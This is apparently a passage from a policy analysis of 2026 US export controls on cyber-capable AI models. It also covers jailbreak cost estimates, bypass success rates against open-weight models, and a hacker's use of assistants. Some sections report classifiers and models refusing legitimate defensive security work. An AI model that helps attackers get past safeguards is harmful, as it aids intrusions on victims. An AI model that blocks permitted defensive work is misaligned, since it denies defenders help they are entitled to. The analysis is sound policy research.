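An attacker whom one model refuses can try another, which may be much easier to jailbreak. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks. The estimate was more than $14,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted every attack. It was under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, it was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every field and $24 for one that worked only for cyberattacks.

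These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI found that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. It also held back some attacks, so the two stronger models may have weaknesses it didn't look for. It published the results four weeks after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, so they are weaker evidence about the safeguards that Amazon's researchers faced.

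The safeguards of leading Chinese open-weight models are weaker still. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), another FAR.AI study, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but their attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases, and the model kept nearly all its ability. DeepSeek cannot repair the copies that others have downloaded. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, so those tasks required no bypass.

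FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends largely on the frontier models with the weakest safeguards that attackers can reach. Fable 5 was among the worst choices for anyone who needs only moderately skilled help, and removing it left models that were easier to jailbreak in place. But a cheap jailbreak of a less capable model does not give an attacker the abilities that only a more capable model has. $14,000 is also not much money to an intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang, so a developer has to rely more on noticing their attempts and closing their accounts.

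### Mythos 5 and the lag of open-weight models

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. If so, attackers had no equal substitute for it in June.

A similar model from another developer might not have been far off. On 26 June OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitBench. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, but did not produce a complete exploit by itself. By 3 September OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it said surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI's claim was about general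 ability, but Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that it was true of cyber work too. If so, Mythos 5's lead over its nearest American rival lasted less than three months.

American rivals also have safeguards, so an attacker's practical substitute is often an open-weight model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the most careful public estimate of how far those models trail the frontier. AISI tested them on 70 short tasks, each covering one skill, and on simulated networks that require whole attacks. It then matched them with earlier closed models, whose weights are private, that had performed about as well.

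| Open-weight model | Type of test | Comparable closed model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Single skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Whole attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Single skills | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Whole attacks | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the results for whole attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their abilities.

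AISI and CAISI jointly ran the next test on a stronger model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the top level, running arbitrary code, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

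Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 in AISI's April tests, which again implies a lag of about five months. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before April. According to The Decoder, Chinese models have improved steadily since early 2025 without catching up with the American trend.

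Open models took four to seven months to match the closed models of last winter, but that lag doesn't predict how long they will take to match Mythos 5. AISI makes the same point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured. The top scores have since risen again. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench less than two months after Kimi K3 scored 32%.

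For this comparison, CAISI and AISI turned off the American models' safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An attacker who can't bypass GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards may therefore get more from Kimi K3, even though Sol is the better model.

Open models are also cheap. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, seven would give the attacker better than even odds of succeeding at least once. In practice, though, a model often gets stuck at the same place every time, and each failed attempt on a real network gives the defenders another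 chance to notice.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks open-weight models have already made it futile to control one developer. He describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. Uren believes the same person could now get as much help from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model running on an ordinary computer. He calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on better security.

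For ordinary hacking, the evidence supports Uren and fits the British finding that this autumn's AI-driven attacks relied on cheap tools and familiar weaknesses. It does not support him for the hardest work. Kimi K3 reached full code execution on none of the flaws in ExploitBench, so attackers could not use it to replace a model that did so on half of them. If the only alternative to Mythos 5 is an open-weight model, the example in which a control stops 20 attacks in 100 is more realistic than the one in which it stops two.

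Those 20 attacks assume 100 attempts, though, and hardly any attacker could have used Mythos 5 to make an attempt, because Anthropic had never sold it to the public. A control on it could prevent harm only if a selected organisation misused the model or let someone else in, which had reportedly happened with its predecessor. So the model with the weakest substitutes was also the one attackers were least likely to reach.

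### Whether a lead of months is worth protecting

Supporters of controls can accept all of this and still argue that five months is a long time in computer security. AISI regards the gap as time to prepare, in which defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If a software maker repairs a flaw in July, an attacker who downloads a better model in December can use that flaw only against victims who haven't installed the repair.

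This is a good argument for restricting who gets the strongest models. It supports the order of 12 June less well, because a lead protects people only if defenders can use it, and the order took both models away from them too for two weeks. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which returned Mythos 5 to listed organisations and left Fable 5 under control, fits the argument much better.

Supporters of controls can also cite the limits on chipmaking equipment, which Cody accepts have slowed China down. He thinks the lesson doesn't apply to models, because chips are heavy objects made in a few factories, while a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. He is right about open-weight models, and about closed models if someone steals the weights, but users of a hosted model never receive the file. Anthropic cut off every user within hours, so the difficulty in June was that substitutes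 were available, not that Anthropic couldn't withhold its model.

Controls can also increase that supply. The R Street Institute argues that the order showed foreign governments that Washington may cut off American models at any time without explanation, which gave them a reason to build their own or buy from someone else. A customer who switches to an open Chinese model may not come back when the control ends. One 18-day order probably had little of this effect, but repeated orders would shorten the lead the government wanted to protect.

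Another reply to the critics is that if GPT-5.5 gives attackers the same help as Fable 5, that is as much a reason to restrict both models as to release both. FAR.AI's results strengthen this reply as it applies to American developers, because every weakness it found has a defence that some other developer already uses. Its proposed minimum standard would bring the weakest models' safeguards closer to the strongest, and governments could begin by requiring it for the AI they buy. The reply fails for open-weight models once their weights are public, and Washington has few ways to enforce restrictions on Chinese developers.

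The reply also applies only to help that is worth blocking. Eight models could write the demonstration in Amazon's report, and one of them was small and cheap. Extending the June order to all of them would have removed most coding assistants from the market, and Kimi K2.7 would still have written the demonstration.

### How the government treated later models

The government also sought some restraint from OpenAI, through a request. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. According to Axios, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

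OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. About 20 organisations took part, and the government approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company publicly objected that this "shouldn't" become normal practice because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as a transitional step while agencies built the testing framework that the president had ordered on 2 June.

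CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That description hardly fits the rules Anthropic faced a month earlier, when it needed a licence to let its own foreign engineers use Fable 5.

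GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a small group of testers would get its strongest cyber features. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. The rollout began with businesses on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists automated monitoring whenever the model uses tools and stronger training against jailbreaks, but mentions no government restriction.

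At launch, Astra could do defensive tasks such as secure code review, while OpenAI blocked exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Critics of the June order had described what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 as secure code review. Within three months, a kind of work central to that dispute was an advertised use of a more capable model.

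In November OpenAI added a model for vetted users, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes. Security teams can apply to use the model through a programme called Daybreak.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI rated it Critical as well, and it later took control of AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that ordinary subscribers and programmers who pay by the amount of text could use it from the first day. OpenAI set the terms of access itself, with stricter cyber safeguards that it said might hamper some vulnerability research and security testing (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). There was apparently no export control on the model and no request to delay it.

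GPT-6.2 Astra is a very capable attacker when its safeguards are off, as they were in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public can use it because of its developer's safeguards, as was true of Fable 5 in June. However, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's disclosure that it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted what both new models refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly solved.

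Despite the later releases, the June order may still have been useful when Lutnick signed it, since no rival was then selling a model of that level, and defenders had five more months to prepare before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. OpenAI had also cooperated where officials say Anthropic refused. But one official had said in June that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government before release. Nobody has said publicly that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so, under the voluntary testing process or otherwise. In practice, the government has let developers sell models at least as capable as the ones it controlled, relying on safeguards it knows are imperfect.

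## What restrictions and stricter safeguards cost defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to organisations it had chosen for defensive work, so the June order took that model away from defenders and hardly anyone else. Fable 5 is harder to judge, because attackers could buy it too. Critics claim the order hurt defence more than attack, but that depends on how much these models were helping defenders and how quickly defenders could use that help to fix flaws.

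### Why defenders have more to do

After the online shop's programmer confirms and repairs the invoice flaw, she still has to test that the page works for the right customer. Then she looks for the same mistake on the order and return pages. If the mistake was in a component that thousands of shops use, its maintainers have to publish a repaired version and every shop has to install it. Many companies test a new version before installing it, in case it breaks something else.

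Defenders have to close every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works. *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025) calls this a "fundamental asymmetry". If a company has 20 flaws and a 90% chance of closing each one, the chance that it closes all 20 is about 12%.

Defenders have the advantage that once everyone has installed a patch, no attacker can use that flaw again, however good their model is. A head start with a strong model therefore helps defenders only if they finish patching in time.

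### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic reported the first results of Project Glasswing in May, six weeks after it began. According to its update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

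Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it is a count of repairs. Like most of the companies in the programme, Mozilla owns its code and employs people to fix it. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks likewise contained over five times as many patches as usual.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and most of what it found has not yet been fixed. The maintainers of wolfSSL, a component that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections, have fixed a flaw that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

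| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The May figures for reports and repairs come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs while its detailed ledger listed only 202, and he suspected that nobody had reviewed the ledger carefully.

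He also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the findings it had checked were real, since the ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than repaired ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because withdrawals make up 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% expected from Anthropic's figure, although more may follow as maintainers review the rest. Garrity's evidence on severity is more troubling. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The headline count of serious flaws is therefore probably too high wherever it relies on the model's own ratings.

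The security specialist Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" and objecting that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing a flaw before users have installed the patch would help attackers. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, before publishing details.

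### Repair is now the slow step

A person has to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity, and write a report. Then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to design a repair. Anthropic says this takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. These maintainers were already flooded with worthless AI-generated bug reports from other people.

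Companies that patch their own code do so much faster. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview, so for ordinary repairs the organisation using the model seems to matter more than having the best model.

The discovery of software flaws has kept accelerating. *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that the security firm Chainguard's Athena project had confirmed over a dozen flaws in one open-source program during a six-hour Mythos run. Most would let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in.

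The federal government responded with Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for flaw reports that the president ordered on 2 June. The White House launched it on 14 July, but the clearinghouse cannot order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

A month later, specialists told Cybersecurity Dive they doubted it could handle the volume. Reports arrive through a system run by the CERT Coordination Center, which Moussouris said had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be "a juicy target". Stamos, who led the open letter, saw no need for the government to step in. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, was more positive about one task, telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it.

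The part Lorenc picked out is the most promising, because the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting and can tell a water company which patch to install right away. Sorting reports also saves maintainers some time, but it doesn't give them more programmers. Anthropic's new $35 million fund for open-source security has a similar limit, because it pays in credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use the credits to draft a patch, but someone who knows the project still has to check it.

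### When wider access helps attackers first

If people find flaws much faster than they repair them, giving everyone a better model may help attackers for a while. Anthropic accepts this, and warned in its May update that the period in which flaws are "rapidly discovered and slowly patched" brings new risks.

Suppose a new model can find 500 flaws in widely used software, and older models can find 100 of them. If maintainers have fixed only 50 when the new model goes on general sale, attackers can use the other 450, compared with at most 100 using the older models. Once maintainers have fixed more than 400, attackers with the new model have fewer than 100 left, and the release no longer leaves them better off than they were at the start.

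Open-source software is still early in that process, since the repairs in the September figures amount to less than 2% of the suspected flaws. The danger also continues after a repair is published. Cybersecurity Dive reports that attackers can now use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. In March, the security company Mandiant found that patches came out an average of seven days after exploits.

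This is a strong argument against selling a model like Mythos 5 without safeguards, which Anthropic never proposed. It doesn't justify taking the model from organisations that were using it to repair their own software. It also weakens one of the critics' claims, because if repair is the slow step, defenders who lose their best tool for finding flaws still have many known flaws to fix.

### What the June shutdown interrupted

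Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing shortly before the order arrived. On 2 June it added 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were reportedly among them. ENISA was to be the first EU body with access, according to people familiar with the plan cited in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

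Techzine reported that during the shutdown Anthropic told ENISA it could no longer have access, but that a small group of other members kept theirs. Anthropic did not explain why. Those members may still have been using Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. According to Anthropic, some American members, as well as the foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the controls ended.

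Restoring the models only for Americans would have been complicated for customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could breach the rules if a foreign employee or contractor used a controlled model even indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that passes requests to it. A bank with programmers in several countries might have had to switch off its code scanner for some of them, or find out the nationality of everyone whose code it scanned.

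At the pace of Glasswing's first six weeks, 18 days would have produced about 4,000 more findings that Anthropic counted as high or critical, which is a rough upper limit on the lost discoveries. The real loss was probably much smaller, because early scans pick up the easiest flaws, some members kept access, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. Most of the findings were also delayed, not lost. The newest members probably suffered most, because a water company that joined on 2 June had no backlog of findings to work on, and ENISA had barely started.

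### The cost of false alarms

The shutdown ended after 18 days, but Fable 5 came back with the new classifier, which raised more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic did not say how many more.

A classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still block many harmless requests, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a model receives a million requests and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of those blocks 990. If it also wrongly blocks 5% of the other 999,000 requests, that adds 49,950 blocks. About 98% of the 50,940 blocked requests would be harmless.

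Tightening the classifier soon blocks many more harmless requests for each extra malicious one it stops. Suppose the developer wants to catch 999 of the 1,000 malicious requests, and this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. The classifier then stops nine more malicious requests and blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, or 2,220 for each extra malicious request stopped. That can still be worthwhile if a single missed request could lead to an attack on a hospital. A false alarm on Fable 5 also does fairly little harm, since the user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

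The numbers are invented, and Anthropic's figure of over 99% covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is not a catch rate for malicious requests in general. An average also doesn't show who gets blocked. A person who reads suspicious code all day may trigger a cybersecurity classifier every hour, while someone writing a recipe app may never notice it.

Moussouris called the stricter safeguards "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She wrote that every American developer was now under pressure to add similar ones to avoid being singled out for controls.

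Part of the loss to defenders was temporary, since Anthropic allowed searches for flaws in source code again with Fable 5.1 in September. The pressure she describes is hard to separate from developers' own caution. OpenAI also accepted that it would block some legitimate defensive work on GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but it was following its own rules for Critical models.

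### Verified access for known defenders

A developer can avoid some false alarms by finding out who the user is. With verified access, a security professional proves their identity and describes their work, and the developer then relaxes the safeguards on their account.

The three main American developers all ran such programmes by late 2026. Anthropic expanded its own in October, and existing Glasswing members are moving into the top tier, according to the programme's home page, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

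| Programme and tier | What it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 people |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people |
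| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work on general models without the outer cyber filters | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Exploit testing and advanced research on special cyber models | Individuals and organisations |
| Google, Fairwind | Finding and repairing flaws with a cyber version of Gemini | Governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms first |

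Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for deciding on Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access. Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. Anthropic retains data from most users to look for misuse, and it forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data at every tier.

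Removing the filters around a model may not be enough to let defenders use it for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test with requests for such work, including building chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of the requests with its usual filters and only 2% through Daybreak Blue, because the model itself had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for this work and offers through Daybreak Red, answered 95%. One request was for a tool to access the protected login data in someone's browser. Such a tool is useful to thieves as well as testers, so OpenAI checks identities and requires individual users to have a physical security key.

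### Who gets left out

An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access but not the tier that allows exploit development, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been in business for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service cannot join yet, because Bedrock does not support the human review that Anthropic requires.

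Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lets organisations give access only to their own security staff, which many small hospitals and town water companies don't have. They could hire a security firm, but under Anthropic's rules that firm needs a second approval before it uses the relaxed safeguards for clients. Fairwind launched in September with more than 650 partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). That is many times Glasswing's original membership, but still a tiny share of the organisations that attackers target.

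Foreign defenders still depend partly on the US government, which reviews every application for Specialized Access together with Anthropic. A European grid operator that wants to test its systems with that level of access therefore can't rely on Anthropic's trust alone.

The developers also gain considerable commercial power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets the best model can offer a service its rivals can't match. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

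Anthropic's more promising idea is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that in August it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. Anthropic is also building the model into other companies' security products, and OpenAI lets firms such as IBM and Cisco build its models into theirs, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Paganini's *Claude Helps Secure Open Source as Anthropic Offers Free Vulnerability Scanning* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a free scanner for open-source maintainers in October.

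This way, a small hospital could benefit from Mythos through a product it already buys, without passing any check itself. But an attacker could also scan someone else's open-source program and learn from the suggested repairs where its flaws are.

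## Whether export control law fits a model used over the internet

Developers decide who may use their strongest models by checking identities and monitoring accounts. The Commerce Department's 12 June order restricted access by nationality instead, using laws that officials had mostly applied to goods, designs and software leaving the country. When a programmer in Toronto asked Fable 5 to repair her shop's invoice page, the model stayed on Anthropic's servers and she received only its answer. Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to give her that answer, although the department had never before treated the use of an AI model as an export.

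### The two grounds in Lutnick's letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on dual-use exports. It allows the Commerce Department to put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department can do so by telling a single company that it needs a licence.

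Under the Act, several agencies must first jointly identify a technology as emerging or foundational and give the public notice. They have to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would slow its spread. That would have led them to consider the Chinese models discussed earlier. Four House members asked Lutnick whether his department had followed this process (the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler told a House committee that the law required no review by other agencies.

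Kessler may be right, because waiting months for consultation would largely defeat the purpose of an interim control. But his reading would let the department call any technology "emerging" and control it at once, without first justifying the label.

The other provision is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces under the Act. BIS can require a licence for specific exports if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. This power applies only if the regulations cover the item and the company is exporting, re-exporting or transferring it.

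Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave BIS evidence for its finding of risk. The firm finds the order's scope harder to justify, because the military intelligence rules concern particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in every country, for any purpose. The firm knows of no precedent for an order that broad.

The department could answer that a ban limited to Russia would achieve little, because a Russian officer can open an account through Toronto as easily as from Moscow. That is true of most things sold over the internet. But the officer could also pay an American to open the account, and the order did not restrict Americans.

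### How a letter binds one company

An agency usually publishes a draft regulation, takes comments and then publishes a final version, which can take a year or more. But an "is informed" letter applies as soon as the company receives it. The Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government keeps the letters private but often follows them with a public rule. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia learned by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and the department published a rule for the whole industry that October.

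Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A chipmaker knows what it is shipping and to whom, so it can file an application for each foreign buyer. Anthropic would have had to apply on behalf of people whose nationality it did not know. The House members also asked what criteria the department would use to grant a licence, how long a decision would take and who in the administration would make it.

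A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to sue an agency for acting arbitrarily or skipping public comment. The company can apply for a licence and appeal a refusal, but the appeal goes to the same department. Courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave them.

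Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, did sue. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Despite the exemption, courts can hear claims that an order exceeded the Act.

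Legion filed on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide. The department could therefore use such an order again for a few weeks without any court having ruled on whether it is lawful.

### What crosses the border

The Act covers technology, which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. For example, a factory's drawings for a thermal camera are technology because a foreign firm could use them to build the camera. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify the item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. It adds that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology mentions "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before anyone sold AI models of this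 kind.

Rozenshtein considers three things the government might be controlling: the weights, the dangerous answers, or any use of the model at all.

Export control law fits the model's weights best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If Anthropic sent the weights to a data centre in Toronto, that would be an export in the ordinary sense. But its customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would not have affected the Toronto programmer.

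A control on dangerous answers has some legal basis too. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for a foreign user, the exploit could count as information necessary for using attack software. Rozenshtein thinks the definition arguably covers such output. The definition would not cover a recipe or an ordinary repair, so the government would need another reason to ban every answer. It could argue that Anthropic's classifiers could not reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so only a complete ban would keep the dangerous ones in the country. Both the legality and the wisdom of the order would then depend on how well the safeguards worked, which is disputed.

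The department's past advice counts against a control on all use. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreign customer who uses software remotely does not receive an export if no technology or source code is transferred. For example, a Canadian engineer can use an American firm's program through a browser to calculate whether a bridge will stand. She gets the result but learns nothing about how to build the program. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June.

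The comparison with Fable 5 is imperfect because the bridge calculation is useful only to someone building that bridge, while an exploit can be dangerous whoever has it. That difference is a reason to control exploits, but the order also covered recipes.

In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that but not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

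The department's later conduct also suggests that it usually looks for something physical to control. In November it wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export chips to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to such companies. The bureau could have regulated the rentals directly if it had been sure that remote use was an export, but it may also have chosen to control chips because they are easier to track than rental contracts.

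If the department does have the power it used in June, other companies could be at risk. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI over the internet could face similar treatment, especially one whose security tools find vulnerabilities. The law firm also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with what these two models could do for an attacker and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

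### Deemed exports inside the United States

The order also applied within the United States, through the rule on deemed exports. That rule exists because a foreign engineer who has studied a design in America can take the knowledge home without shipping anything.

This works well enough for a French engineer at Anthropic who can open and copy the weights. The order treated a French student in Ohio who asks Fable 5 to check her homework the same way, which works badly because she learns nothing that would help anyone build or run the model.

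Even for the engineer, the rule can defeat its purpose. Rozenshtein points out that controlling the weights could keep some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model when the government wanted its safeguards repaired. In the longer term, he thinks American AI companies would find it very hard to hire the foreign specialists they depend on.

The letter of 26 June partly solved this. Oddly, it meant that for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, but needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with them.

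### A list of approved users

On 26 June, Lutnick removed the need for a licence, rather than granting one, so that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*).

This is much closer to ordinary export control, in which officials consider who will receive an item and whether they might pass it on. Anthropic already knew who its Mythos 5 customers were and could enforce the list by closing accounts.

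Mayer Brown compares the letter with a staged release announced the same day by another developer, which it does not name. Semafor identifies the developer as OpenAI, which was starting its limited preview of GPT-5.6. Both companies ended up with a model that only approved organisations could use, but OpenAI limited access following a request, without a finding about military intelligence or a theory of what counts as an export.

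The law let officials compel a developer to comply, which mattered only if the developer refused an informal request. Such a request also leaves the developer with no order to challenge in court.

### Intrusion software and encryption

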